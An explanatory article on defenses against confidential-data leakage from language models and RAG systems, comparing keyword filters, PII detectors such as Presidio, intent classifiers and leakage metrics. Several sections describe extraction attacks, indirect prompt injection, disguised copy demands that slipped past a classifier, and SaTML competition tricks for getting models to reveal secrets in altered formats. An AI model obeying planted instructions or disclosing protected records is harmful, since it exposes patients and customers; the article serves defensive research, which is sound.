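# Can prompt sanitization and document filtering stop a language model from leaking confidential data?

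## How confidential text gets into a language model and how leakage is measured

A large language model learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and answers requests by generating text piece by piece. Hospitals, banks and software companies connect these models to private documents such as patient records, internal email and contracts, so that staff or customers can ask about them in ordinary language. Leakage occurs when an answer discloses confidential text to someone who has no right to see it.

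Operators try to prevent leakage mostly with software around the model. Prompt sanitization removes instructions to leak data, or private values, from a request before the model receives it. Document filtering, also called sensitivity gating, withholds or redacts sensitive documents before the model can read them. Software can also check the finished answer. How much these measures can achieve depends first on where the confidential text is.

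### In the weights or in the context

Confidential text can be in a language model's weights or in its context. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. A model can store some of that text closely enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorization. The context is all the text that the model receives for one answer. It comes from documents or messages that the operator holds and can label, cut or leave out next time. Text in the weights isn't stored as a document that anyone could open and redact, so after training a filter can act only on the request and the answer.

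The context has several sources. One is the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which come before the user's message. Developers sometimes put passwords or internal rules there. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, advises against this in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, which tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. Another source is the conversation, since users paste in their own data. That data can also end up in the weights if the operator later trains on it, so OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* recommends removing user data from training material.

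The third source is retrieved documents, the subject of most published experiments on filtering. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents from a collection called the knowledge base and adds them to the context before the model answers. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes this as moving part of the system's knowledge out of the weights and into an external store. The store is easier to update than a model and, in principle, easier to protect, but every request adds some of its contents to the model's context.

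Withholding confidential documents from a language model entirely would defeat the purpose, because the model may need them to answer questions. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines protected knowledge as content that may support an answer but that the answer must not reveal beyond what a disclosure policy permits. For example, a hospital assistant may need to read a patient's file to tell a nurse which drug to avoid, but reading the same file out to a visitor would be a leak.

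### One request through a RAG system

Before anyone asks such a hospital assistant a question, software splits each document into chunks, passages that the system stores and retrieves as units. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that chunk size is a compromise, because long chunks bury the central point and short ones break up the meaning. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors that are close together.

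A user now asks about the common side effects of radiation therapy. The system converts the question into a vector q and compares it with the vector d of each stored chunk, often by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The system keeps the k best matches, and a second model, the reranker, may reorder them more precisely. Software then combines the system prompt, the selected chunks and the question into one prompt, which the language model uses to write its answer. The experiments compared in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) retrieve between 2 and 20 items per request.

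The operator can intervene at four points on this path:

- When the request arrives, a request check can refuse it. The check may be a keyword filter, which looks for listed words or patterns, or an intent classifier, a model that judges whether the user is trying to extract protected text. A refusal here means that the search never runs.
- Also before the search, query rewriting can have a model restate the request and pass on only the restatement. (Many RAG systems already contain a rewriter, but its job is to improve the search results.)
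- Between the search and the assembled prompt, sensitivity gating can drop, redact or summarize chunks.
- After the model has written its answer, an output filter can compare the text with the retrieved chunks, or look for private values in it, before the user receives anything.

Operators can also instruct the model, in the system prompt, not to reveal the documents. This takes little effort but is not very reliable. OWASP warns that models do not always follow such instructions, and Arzanipour and colleagues report that earlier studies found this kind of prompting only marginally effective.

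The radiation question comes from Arzanipour and colleagues, who use it to show how data can leak without a suspicious request. The chunks closest to the question may include a particular patient's file, and the model may then mention identifying details that nobody asked for. A check on the request would miss this, because the question is harmless and the search has not yet run. The problem can be detected only after the file is retrieved, which is a reason to place at least one defense after the search.

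### Two aims under one name

"Prompt sanitization" has two different meanings in the literature, and results for one do not carry over to the other. In the first, the operator trusts the model but not the user, and wants to protect stored data from the user. Sanitizing then means removing anything from the user's request that might induce the model to disclose what it has been given.

In its second meaning, sanitization protects the user from the company that runs the model. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for techniques that remove, mask or generalize parts of a prompt before it leaves an environment that the user trusts. The paper assumes that both the model and the connection to it may be hostile. It excludes leaks of anything other than the user's own query, such as the extraction of training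 data.

In *PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026), software on the user's machine replaces sensitive passages with placeholders and keeps a private table of what each one stands for. The remote model receives only the masked prompt and answers using the placeholders, and the local software then puts the original values back. Restoring the values makes sense when the reader owns the data, but it would undo the protection if the reader were someone the operator wanted to keep out.

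The main subject here is the protection of stored data from the person asking. Masking the asker's own data matters mostly because it relies on similar tools, with similar weaknesses. (There is a stray third usage as well: *PISanitizer* (2025) applies the term to the removal of planted instructions from the context.)

### Who gets the text out

NIST, the US standards institute, classifies attackers by what they want, what they can access and what they know, according to a summary by the OECD. In most experiments on leakage from a RAG system, the attacker is simply a user. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing extraction attacks under equal conditions, gives this attacker 200 requests and the final answers to them. The attacker does not know how the system is configured but can usually guess what its documents are about. A typical attack request has one part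 that steers the search toward a topic and another that tells the model to repeat what it received. The number of requests matters when interpreting results. *SNAPRAG* (2026) tracks some of its attacks over 2,000 requests, ten times as many as *LeakDojo* allows.

Arzanipour and colleagues classify attackers by their access and prior knowledge. Some can only observe the system from outside, while insiders can inspect the model or the stored vectors, and attackers in either group may already know some of the documents. A former employee with an old copy of the files, for example, would be an outsider with prior knowledge. Such knowledge makes membership inference worthwhile, a smaller leak in which the attacker learns only whether a certain document is in the knowledge base. If the knowledge base holds the records of one treatment program, confirming that a patient's record is there suggests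 the patient's diagnosis, even if the system discloses none of the record's text.

In another attack, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the system will later retrieve, instead of sending a request. The model may then obey those instructions while serving someone else. Xu and colleagues center their survey on the point that control over external content can be enough to extract protected knowledge, without access to the model or to the user's prompt.

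Users who mean no harm can also cause leaks, as with the radiation question. The experiments cover accidental leaks less than deliberate ones, probably because accidental leaks are harder to stage. A defense that works by recognizing bad intent can't detect them, because the user has none.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the defense itself. An adaptive attack is designed with a particular defense in mind. Xu and colleagues reviewed 135 works on RAG security and found that few defenses had been tested against one. A low leakage figure therefore often shows how a defense performed against attacks that predate it.

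### The measures

To count leaks, researchers have to decide when an answer contains a protected text. The strictest definition covers only verbatim leakage, where the answer includes a passage of the text word for word. For near copies, Arzanipour and colleagues count a document as leaked if its similarity to the answer reaches a threshold τ, so the count depends on how similarity is measured.

The commonest choice is ROUGE-L, a score that researchers first used to grade automatic summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, the protected text m words and the answer n words, then

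recall = L / m, precision = L / n, F1 = 2L / (m + n)

Semantic similarity is the main alternative. It compares the embedding vectors of the two texts, usually with the same cosine formula as the search step, so rewording lowers the score less as long as the meaning stays close.

Researchers use such scores to calculate an attack success rate, the share of attempts that leak something, but they differ on what counts as a leak. *RAGLeak* (2026) counts an extraction as successful if its ROUGE-L score exceeds 0.5. Qi and colleagues count a request as successful if another language model rates the answer as informative and the search returned at least one document from the attacker's target set. This definition does not require copying, so an ordinary helpful answer can qualify, and a defense that lets the system keep answering will hardly lower the rate. Zhang and colleagues renamed their version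 "successful leak trigger" because they expected the usual name to cause confusion.

A success rate measures how often an attack extracts something, while the share of chunks recovered measures how much it extracts. *SNAPRAG* counts a chunk as recovered if the attacker's collection contains a passage with a ROUGE-L F1 above 0.5 against it, and defines the extraction rate as the share of the knowledge base recovered. Zhang and colleagues instead divide by the most chunks the attacker could have obtained, which is the number of requests times the number of chunks per request.

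The two measures can differ widely. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, one attack on a collection of scientific abstracts, with Google's Gemini-3-flash as the model, drew a leak from every one of its 200 requests but obtained only 6.7% of the possible chunks, because the searches kept returning the same few. Another attack, on a corpus of company email with DeepSeek-V3, reached 85.7% of the possible chunks in its searches, but only 0.2% of its requests made the model disclose any. They found that total leakage is close to the product of search coverage and leak frequency. A defense can therefore reduce leakage by lowering either rate, and a study that reports only one doesn't show how much text leaked overall.

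### A patient record in other words

An invented example shows what word overlap misses. Suppose the knowledge base contains this 22-word record:

> Maria Keller, aged 46, came to the ward on 3 May with pancreatitis from heavy drinking. She lost her job in April.

Under some defense, the system gives a stranger this answer:

> Excess alcohol inflamed the pancreas of Maria Keller, 46, who entered hospital on the third of May, having become unemployed the month before.

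The stranger now knows everything in the record, but the longest sequence it shares with the answer is "Maria Keller 46 on May", which is five words. With 23 words in the answer, F1 is 10/45, or 0.22. This is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the study counts the answer as a successful defense. In paraphrased leakage like this, the model reveals the facts in other words, or in another language or format.

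Now suppose the system copies the record but replaces the name and age with "A patient". The answer has 20 words and shares 18 of them with the record, so its F1 is 0.86 and it counts as a leak, although Maria Keller would prefer this answer. In a third case, an exact copy of the record appears in the middle of a 200-word answer. If the study scores the whole answer, the extra words lower F1 to 0.20.

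| Answer | Shared words | ROUGE-L F1 | Leak at 0.5? | Facts disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 5 | 0.22 | no | 6 of 6 |
| Copy without name and age | 18 | 0.86 | yes | 4 of 6 |
| Exact copy inside 200 words | 22 | 0.20 | no | 6 of 6 |

Recall, which Zhang and colleagues use for their leak trigger, would catch the exact copy because all 22 words of the record appear in it. It would miss the paraphrase, whose recall is 5/22, or 0.23.

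The last column of the table counts facts, which is also a published method. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) used a language model to split each record into single claims and rate how far the sanitized text still supported each one. They studied datasets that an institution sanitizes and then releases, so there is no live system to query, but the measurement problem is the same. Their simulated attacker starts with three paraphrased facts about a person, looks for the matching record and reads the other facts from it. The privacy score runs from 0, where everything is disclosed, to 1.

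Xin and colleagues used a language model to remove personal details from patient profiles in medical licensing exams, then paraphrased the text. The resulting privacy was 0.83 on a score based on ROUGE-L but 0.33 on the claim-by-claim score. Unsanitized records already scored 0.71 on the ROUGE-L version, so most of the apparent protection didn't come from sanitization. That baseline is presumably high because an attacker who can only match words often fails to find the right record from paraphrased clues. Xin and colleagues stress that, by the claim-by-claim score, 74% of the information survived a commercial Microsoft tool that removes personal identifiers, but the comparable figure for untouched records is 85%.

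### Strong on one measure, weak on another

Defenses that change the wording of an answer do best on word overlap, whether or not the answer still reveals confidential facts. Qi and colleagues tested an instruction to summarize retrieved documents instead of repeating them. On Vietnamese medical questions, against an attack that uses random search terms, the instruction cut the word-overlap score from 100 to 4.17. The search measure stayed at 7.5, so the model was still receiving as much of the knowledge base as before. A summary of a patient file can be harmless, or it can reveal confidential facts as the paraphrase of Maria Keller's record does, and the word-overlap score does not distinguish between the two.

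The same caution applies to attacks that ask ordinary-sounding questions and never request a copy. One of these, IKEA, scored 1.98 on word overlap in the same undefended test, which makes it look nearly harmless next to the attack that scored 100. Part of that gap comes from how the score is calculated. When an answer blends several documents, Qi and colleagues compare it with all of them joined together and, by their printed formula, divide that single score by the number of documents retrieved. When an attack makes the model repeat each document separately, each document gets its own score before the division.

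Semantic similarity errs in the other direction, because it can stay high after the secret is removed. Replacing "Maria Keller" with "a patient" hardly changes the overall meaning of a passage, so an embedding comparison will tend to rate the two versions as close. In tests by Qi and colleagues, VAGUE-Gate, a defense that paraphrases the sensitive parts of retrieved passages, provided only moderate protection on this measure. They point out that it leaves most of the surrounding text unchanged. But if the secret is a name or an account number, paraphrasing a few words may be all the operator needs.

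Fixed thresholds also behave differently across kinds of text. In the benign baseline of *RAGLeak*, the success rate under the 0.5 rule is near zero on health-care text and email but between 40% and 44% on program code, probably because a normal answer to a programming question repeats much of the retrieved code. A defense for a code assistant could therefore appear to fail even when no confidential data has leaked.

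Xu and colleagues concluded that confidentiality studies report leakage in incompatible units, so nobody can rank the studies' results by severity. A leakage figure is best compared with the figure for the undefended system in the same experiment, using the same attack and number of requests. It also needs to be reported with a measure of usefulness, because a system can avoid all leakage by refusing every request.

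## Keyword lists and pattern matching

Keyword filters are the simplest defense because they check only the wording of a text. The same filter can run on a request, on a document before it enters the model's context, or on the finished answer.

### From word lists to name recognition

A keyword filter might refuse requests that contain "system prompt", "password" or the code name of an internal project. In documents and answers, it might replace patients' names with a placeholder. The filter usually ignores capitalization, but otherwise it only catches words spelled exactly as they are on its list.

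A regular expression describes a format instead of a word. US social security numbers have three digits, two digits and four digits, separated by hyphens, so one short expression covers them all. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses seven such patterns to clean resumes before a language model reads them. Some patterns depend on the neighboring text. For example, a date counts as a date of birth only after "DOB" or "Date of birth", so employment dates stay in.

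Software can also check card numbers using their last digit, which is a checksum. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total for a valid number is a multiple of 10. Only one random number in ten passes, so the test removes most of the order numbers and serial numbers that look like card numbers.

Names have no fixed format, so operators find them with a named-entity recognizer, a model trained on labeled text to mark people, places and organizations by their spelling and the surrounding words. Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft and a common baseline in published tests, combines patterns with a recognizer from the spaCy software library. *Hardening x402* (2026) explains that Presidio attaches a confidence score to each finding, and the operator can discard findings below a cutoff. The scores are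 rule-of-thumb weights, so a cutoff of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the remaining findings are correct.

It matters where the operator puts the filter. Redacting a stored document hides the value from everyone, including the nurse who needs it. Filtering the answer can spare the nurse and stop the visitor, but then the filter has to recognize the value in whatever form the model writes it, and the user has some influence over that form. Nobody can change the spelling of a stored card number by asking a question. A pattern that is reliable on documents may therefore be much less reliable on answers. (Output filters that look for passages copied from the documents are a separate technique.)

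### How much the detectors find

A detector's recall is the share of personal details that it finds, so low recall means leaks. Its precision is the share of its findings that really are personal details, so low precision means damage to harmless text. F1 combines the two, as it does for word overlap.

In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) generated 100 tidy texts and 560 messy ones with typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or mixed languages, all containing invented personal details. They compared the recall of several detectors, including Presidio and Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model prompted to list the details.

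| Type of detail | Presidio, tidy text | Presidio, messy text | Qwen, tidy text | Qwen, messy text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security number | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| IP address | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Email address | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Person's name | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Phone number | 0.80 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Card number | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
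| Place name | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.47 |

Presidio's patterns work well on rigid formats even in badly written text, because they hardly depend on the surrounding words. They miss items when the format itself varies, as in email addresses with "at" and "dot" written out, phone numbers with an extension, and card numbers with odd spacing. Detection was worst for place names, although the test made these difficult because the generator had invented towns such as "Salaston", which no model could have seen in training.

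Some of Qwen's errors would do no harm in a redaction tool. It often labeled a card number as a social security number, which counts as a miss, but the tool would still mask the number. But the scoring also counts any overlap between the flagged text and the true detail as a success, which is generous because, as Zafar and Nowaczyk point out, redaction has to cover the whole detail.

Detectors look weaker when the test covers more kinds of data. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages with 51 types of personal information. Presidio's F1 was 0.195, while two general language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 0.597 and 0.636. On the most sensitive tier, which includes health, religion and criminal records, Presidio's recall was 0.07, against 0.74 and 0.77 for the language models. On partial mentions, such as initials or the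 last four digits of a number, its recall was 0.02, against 0.78 and 0.84. Much of this gap probably reflects which types of data Presidio covers rather than how well it detects those types, since a diagnosis, for example, has no format that a pattern could describe.

A newer option is a small model built only for detection. OpenAI's Privacy Filter labels the whole text in one pass, sorts what it finds into eight categories and can run on the operator's own machine. OpenAI reports 94.04% precision and 98.04% recall on the PII-Masking-300k benchmark. According to the *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), many of the apparent errors were mistakes in the benchmark's labels. Correcting them raised precision to 96.79% and hardly changed recall.

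The model scores much lower on other kinds of text. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), a comparison across 32 datasets, reports F1 scores of 0.86 on synthetic personal data, 0.60 on customer support and 0.46 on synthetic medical and legal text. The model still scored well above Presidio. It succeeded most often on details with a regular format, so even a detector that uses context does best on details that patterns already find. Extra training can help a lot. OpenAI raised F1 from 54% to 96% in one specialized domain with a small amount of additional data.

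Published figures for the same tool can differ widely. In *PIIBench* (2026), which counts a detection only if its boundaries and label are exactly right, Presidio found none of 23 card numbers, possibly because the benchmark's invented numbers fail the card-number checksum. False alarm rates vary too. On transcripts of math tutoring, *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) measured a recall of 0.747 for Presidio but a precision of only 0.254, because the tool flagged ordinary numbers in the exercises as private. Operators learn more by testing a tool on a few hundred labeled examples of their own text than from these published figures.

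### People without a name in the text

Suppose a detector masks the name and the date in Maria Keller's hospital record. The record still describes a 46-year-old with pancreatitis from heavy drinking who lost her job in April, and her former colleagues could recognize her from those details.

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao et al., 2026) measured this risk with demographic data from a US census survey. A language model wrote medical conversations, chatbot sessions and meeting transcripts about 100 people, and cleaning tools tried to remove the identifying details. The model that wrote the texts then acted as the attacker and guessed the missing attributes. A person counted as identified if the attacker recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough ordinary attributes to narrow the possibilities to fewer than five people in the United States.

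After Presidio cleaned the text, the attacker still identified 41% of the people when their details were in standard form, and 77% when the text used slang or unusual formats. The averages across all tools were 44% and 69%. With standard wording, most of the remaining risk came from combinations of ordinary attributes, since the tools usually removed the direct identifiers. When the text only implied the details, Presidio lowered the identification rate from 32% to 30%. In a smaller test with standard wording, the rate after Presidio was 48% in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. Krčo and colleagues chose people whose attributes made them nearly unique, so these percentages would be too high for an average document.

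Grötzner and Tippe (2026), in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, studied the same weakness in prompts that people send to an outside AI company. Their 127 test prompts included 75 from public collections, 25 synthetic ones containing invented private data, and 27 difficult ones, many of them long personal stories such as requests for career advice. They defined what was sensitive in a codebook based on European data protection law and German trade-secret law. One of its examples of contextual identification is a parent who is the lead engineer on a named project at a named company.

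The proposed remedy is a "privacy gateway", a language model that applies the codebook to each prompt before it leaves the user's control. The gateway deletes sensitive details that the request doesn't need and replaces others with fictional ones, which it uses consistently. It can also generalize a detail, turning "University of Oxford" into "a leading UK university". If it estimates that the general description still fits fewer than five people or organizations, it redacts the detail instead. It then checks the new text once more for details that are revealing in combination.

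| Sensitive information | Cases | Removed by Presidio | Removed by the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data, explicit | 38 | 52.6% | 100% |
| Personal data, from context | 25 | 15.6% | 86.6% |
| Trade secrets, explicit | 39 | 28.8% | 97.6% |
| Trade secrets, from context | 13 | 3.1% | 89.9% |

The samples are small, and the 3.1% looks wrong because the paper's own breakdown by dataset implies about 11%, though either figure is poor. Presidio did badly even on explicit data, partly because the codebook counts employee numbers and project codes as explicit, and Presidio has no patterns for them. The results may also be biased in the gateway's favor, since Gemini 2.5 Pro both rewrote the prompts and did much of the grading. Grötzner and Tippe tried to control for this by having one expert label the whole test set and another review the disagreements.

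The gateway took 14.24 seconds per prompt on average and cost about 1.9 cents, while Presidio took 0.03 seconds. The researchers used Gemini, a cloud model, in place of a local one because the small models they tried on a consumer graphics card could not do the task. Outside an experiment, it would make little sense to send a prompt to one AI company to make it safe for another.

Both methods also made answers less useful, and human judges found the loss severe in 18% of the gateway's cases and 22% of Presidio's. Presidio blanked out "Russians" and "Siberians" in a question about the Mongol invasions. The gateway changed the name of a photo program in a support request, which made the error code in the same request meaningless. Grötzner and Tippe conclude that strong privacy and a useful answer are incompatible for some technical questions.

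### A competition over six characters

None of these texts came from someone trying to beat a particular filter. In 2024, the machine-learning security conference SaTML held a competition that tested such attempts. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) published the chats and describe the rules in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*.

Each defending team had to protect a random string of six letters and digits in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama-2 70B. The team could add instructions to the system prompt, write a Python filter, and write instructions for a language model that acted as another filter. Each part was limited to 512 characters. The filters edited the model's answers, but they could also use the user's message, so a team could make them react to forbidden words in a request. The organizers excluded defenses that made the model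 much less useful in ordinary conversation. They accepted 44 of 72 submissions.

Attackers could practice on every defense as much as they liked, with random secrets. In the scored phase, the secret was fixed and they had ten guesses. They held 137,063 chats in all, and 5,461 of them (4%) led to the secret. They broke every defense at least once.

The 4% figure makes the defenses look stronger than they were because it counts every failed attempt by attackers who later succeeded. In the published counts, attacking teams eventually extracted the secret in 610 of 1,186 pairings of a team with a defense, which works out to 51%. That figure is more relevant to an operator whose users can try again. Longer chats also succeeded more often, at about 11% for those with four to seven user messages compared with about 3% for those with one, though the more skilled attackers may also have been more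 patient.

Lists of forbidden words failed against synonyms and altered spellings. Searching the answer for the secret failed when attackers got the model to write the secret in another format, so the exact string never appeared. Some filters helped attackers by changing the answer only when it contained the true secret, which let an attacker confirm a possible secret without using up a guess.

The three winning defenses all put decoys in the system prompt, false secrets that the model might reveal instead of the real one. They also looked for more than exact copies. One team, Hestia, used a Python filter to search for near copies of the secret and the decoys, allowing for changed capitals or a missing character. The filter then put the whole answer in capitals, and a language model restored ordinary capitalization. Another team, RSLLM, scrambled the capitals in GPT-3.5's answers and had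 a model repair them.

This worked because the secret was case-sensitive. If all six characters were letters, an attacker who didn't know the capitalization had ten guesses at 2⁶ = 64 possible secrets. Attackers eventually got through by learning to recognize the decoys and finding other ways to recover the capitalization.

Both models are long out of date, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems, but matching text is still difficult. As Debenedetti and colleagues stress, the defenders knew exactly which short string to protect, while an operator with a store of customer data has no single string to search for. Hestia's members also noticed that six of the seven best defenses used Llama-2. It was harder to get GPT-3.5 to reveal the secret, but once it complied, it could follow more complicated instructions for disguising it. If that holds generally, better models make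 it harder to catch a leak by matching text in the answer.

### One attack in a hundred alarms

An operator can respond to evasion with a longer list or a looser match, but both block more innocent requests. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 10 are hostile. A filter detects 99% of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

attacks caught = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

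innocent requests blocked = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

share of blocks that are attacks = 9.9 / (9.9 + 999.9) ≈ 1%

Detecting every attack would hardly help, because only 10 of the 1,010 blocks would stop attacks. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. Reviewing 1,000 blocks by hand at two minutes each takes more than 33 hours of work every day.

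Benchmarks tend to overstate how precise a detector would be on ordinary traffic, because their texts contain so many sensitive details. The records used by Vats and colleagues contain an average of 24 personal details each. Most ordinary messages contain none, so the same detector would make far fewer correct detections but still raise false alarms, and its precision would drop.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the filter does next. A wrongly masked word in a long document may not matter, but a refusal leaves the user without an answer. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a study based on a large online game in which players try to extract a password, therefore measures both security and the effect on ordinary users. In that study, limiting the assistant to a narrow subject, combining several defenses, and adapting the defense over time improved the balance between the two. A narrow subject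 also makes a word list easier to write. For example, customers of a billing assistant rarely have a reason to mention a system prompt, while programmers who build chatbots mention them often.

### The case for keyword filters

Despite these weaknesses, pattern matching is worth having, mainly because it takes almost no time. In the resume tests by Yashwant and colleagues, patterns alone took 0.20 milliseconds per document and caught 800 of 900 personal details. The 100 they missed were the names of the references, one in each resume. Adding spaCy's name recognizer caught those too and took about 13 milliseconds more, compared with about nine seconds for the call to the language model.

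The perfect score probably overstates how well the approach would work on other documents. All the references' names came from a list of five, every resume had the same layout, and the researchers had already added a list of exceptions because the recognizer labeled the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. The cost figures are more likely to apply to other systems.

The filter never missed the name of the resume's owner, because the software already had that name and searched for it. Many operators can do the same. A hospital, for example, has a list of its patients and can search every answer for their names instead of guessing which words are names. This works particularly well for accidental leaks. When a harmless question about radiation therapy brings up a patient's file, nobody is trying to disguise the name, so it will probably appear in the answer much as it does in the file.

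Pattern filters are also easy to audit. An administrator can read the rules, trace each block to the rule that caused it and expect the same result every time. If a phone number with an extension gets through, someone can add that format and rerun the old test cases. Language models are less predictable. In the tests by Zafar and Nowaczyk, Qwen produced output that the software could not read for 14 of the 560 messy texts, so it detected nothing in those texts.

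Against deliberate attacks, a word list mostly stops people who don't adapt. This effect is hard to measure from the SaTML data, where attackers failed in 576 of the 1,186 pairings, because the defenses used instructions and decoys as well as filters. Yashwant and colleagues recommend keeping patterns as a backup, not as the only control. Zafar and Nowaczyk would run patterns, a name recognizer and a language model side by side and merge their findings, so that a detail gets through only if all three miss it. However, the false alarms from all three methods also add up.

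## Classifiers that judge what a request is after

An intent classifier is a language model that reads each request before the search and categorizes it by what the user is trying to obtain. The software then allows the request, blocks it or passes it on for rewriting. The classifier can avoid two mistakes that keyword filters make. A filter that blocks the word "repeat" will stop a patient who asks about a repeat prescription, but it will let through a request for every document the search has found if the request doesn't use that word.

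### How a classifier reaches a verdict

In *LeakDojo*, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small general-purpose model, as the classifier. Its instructions describe four kinds of attack: attempts to obtain the system prompt, requests for internal data such as customer records or passwords, requests to repeat large amounts of text, and attempts to make the model ignore earlier rules. The classifier labels each request safe, unsafe or unknown. Safe requests go to the search unchanged. If a request is unsafe, the classifier removes the hostile part and passes on the rest as an ordinary question. If the label is "unknown", the system falls back on simple pattern-matching rules that remove common phrases telling a model to disregard its instructions.

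Other designs are stricter. In the benchmark by Qi and colleagues, the classifier decides only whether a request is malicious, and if it is, the system rejects it before running the search. A user whose request is wrongly flagged gets no answer. Under the cleaning approach, that user still gets an answer, though possibly to a slightly different question. But an attacker also gets an answer, and the model writes it from the same retrieved documents.

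A classifier can recognize wordings that nobody thought to list, which is its main advantage over a keyword filter. But it requires an extra model call on every request, and it has no rules that an administrator can read and correct.

### Six attacks with 200 requests each

Zhang and colleagues first measured how much six published attacks could extract with no defense in place. They used four collections: 5,183 scientific abstracts, 3,633 medical documents, 57,638 financial texts and 577,401 company emails. The main experiments used six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-flash. The other eight of the paper's fourteen models appeared only in supplementary tests.

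Two of the attacks, TGTB and GEN-PIDE, prepare their requests without using the system's answers. In the other four (Pirates of the RAG, RAG-Thief, DGEA and IKEA), earlier answers determine where to search next. In these experiments, every request also contained an explicit demand to copy the retrieved text.

The results varied widely by attack and model. Pirates of the RAG recovered 88.3% of the possible chunks from the email collection when the model was Gemini-3-flash, but only 6.8% when it was DeepSeek-V3. RAG-Thief recovered 64.4% with DeepSeek-V3. An operator who tests a system against a single attack therefore learns little about how it would do against others, and changing the model can make the old results useless.

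Much of the difference between models came from how often they obeyed the demand to copy. Zhang and colleagues compared the frequency of leaks with each model's score on IFEval, a benchmark of how well models follow explicit instructions. The correlation was r = 0.578 (p = 0.039). Squaring r gives 0.33, so IFEval scores account for about a third of the variation in leakage. The direction makes sense, since a demand to copy the context is itself an instruction. But the sample is small, and models also differ in how their developers trained them to refuse. (The exact sample size is unclear too. A table in the paper lists fifteen models, and the p-value fits a calculation with thirteen.)

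Leakage also rose with faithfulness, a measure of how closely answers stick to the retrieved documents. An ordinary query rewriter helped poorly aimed attack requests reach more of the collection. Some qualities that operators want in a RAG system therefore make extraction easier, which is a reason to put a separate check in front of the system.

### What the classifier stopped

Zhang and colleagues tested their classifier on a system with DeepSeek-V3 and the financial collection. They ran the original attacks first, then disguised the demand to copy as an ordinary task in two different ways. The table shows the share of possible chunks that each attack recovered, using the disguise that worked better against the classifier.

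| Attack | Original, no defense | Original, classifier | Disguised, classifier | Disguised, classifier and output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGTB | 7.3% | 0.6% | 59.0% | 25.9% |
| GEN-PIDE | 57.5% | 0.2% | 59.6% | 26.5% |
| Pirates of the RAG | 48.7% | 0.2% | 57.9% | 26.9% |
| DGEA | 7.5% | 0.8% | 12.6% | 5.0% |
| IKEA, with a demand to copy | 13.6% | 0.3% | 52.0% | 30.0% |
| RAG-Thief | 30.3% | 2.0% | 23.1% | 9.0% |

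With the classifier in place, five of the six original attacks recovered less than 1% of the possible chunks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the attacks' open requests to repeat the text. When one disguise hid that aim, four of the attacks recovered more than half of the chunks, and adding an output filter roughly halved that. With the other disguise, the three attacks at the top of the table recovered 48% to 52% against the classifier alone and 20% to 22% against both defenses.

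With no defense, TGTB recovered only 7.3%, because DeepSeek-V3 usually did not follow its instruction to copy. The disguised version recovered 59.0% despite the classifier, so the disguise must have made the model comply far more often as well as getting the request past the classifier. For GEN-PIDE, which already worked well, the disguise only returned leakage to its level without the classifier. Zhang and colleagues contrast 59.6% with 7.3% to show how strong their method is, but those figures come from different attacks.

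The figures in the table cover only verbatim leaks and close copies, because Zhang and colleagues count leaks by ROUGE-L recall. After the classifier cleans a request, the system answers what is left, and paraphrased leaks in that answer would not count. The 0.2% for GEN-PIDE therefore shows that the classifier stopped the copying, but not how many confidential facts the remaining answers contained.

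Operators can also use ready-made guard models. Prompt Guard 2, an 86-million-parameter model that detects attempts to override instructions, cut GEN-PIDE to 0.1% and Pirates of the RAG to 12.4%. Llama Guard 3, which is about a hundred times larger, left them at 56.8% and 48.7%, practically the same as no defense. It moderates harmful content, and a request to copy documents about finance isn't harmful in that sense. Neither model stopped the disguised requests.

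Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also found that a general guard can miss requests that a specialized one catches. They gave GPT-4o a few examples and asked it to separate natural questions from attempts to probe the context. GPT-4o flagged 63% to 100% of the requests from each of six earlier attacks. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector of prompt injection, flagged all requests from one attack but only 7% of those from another.

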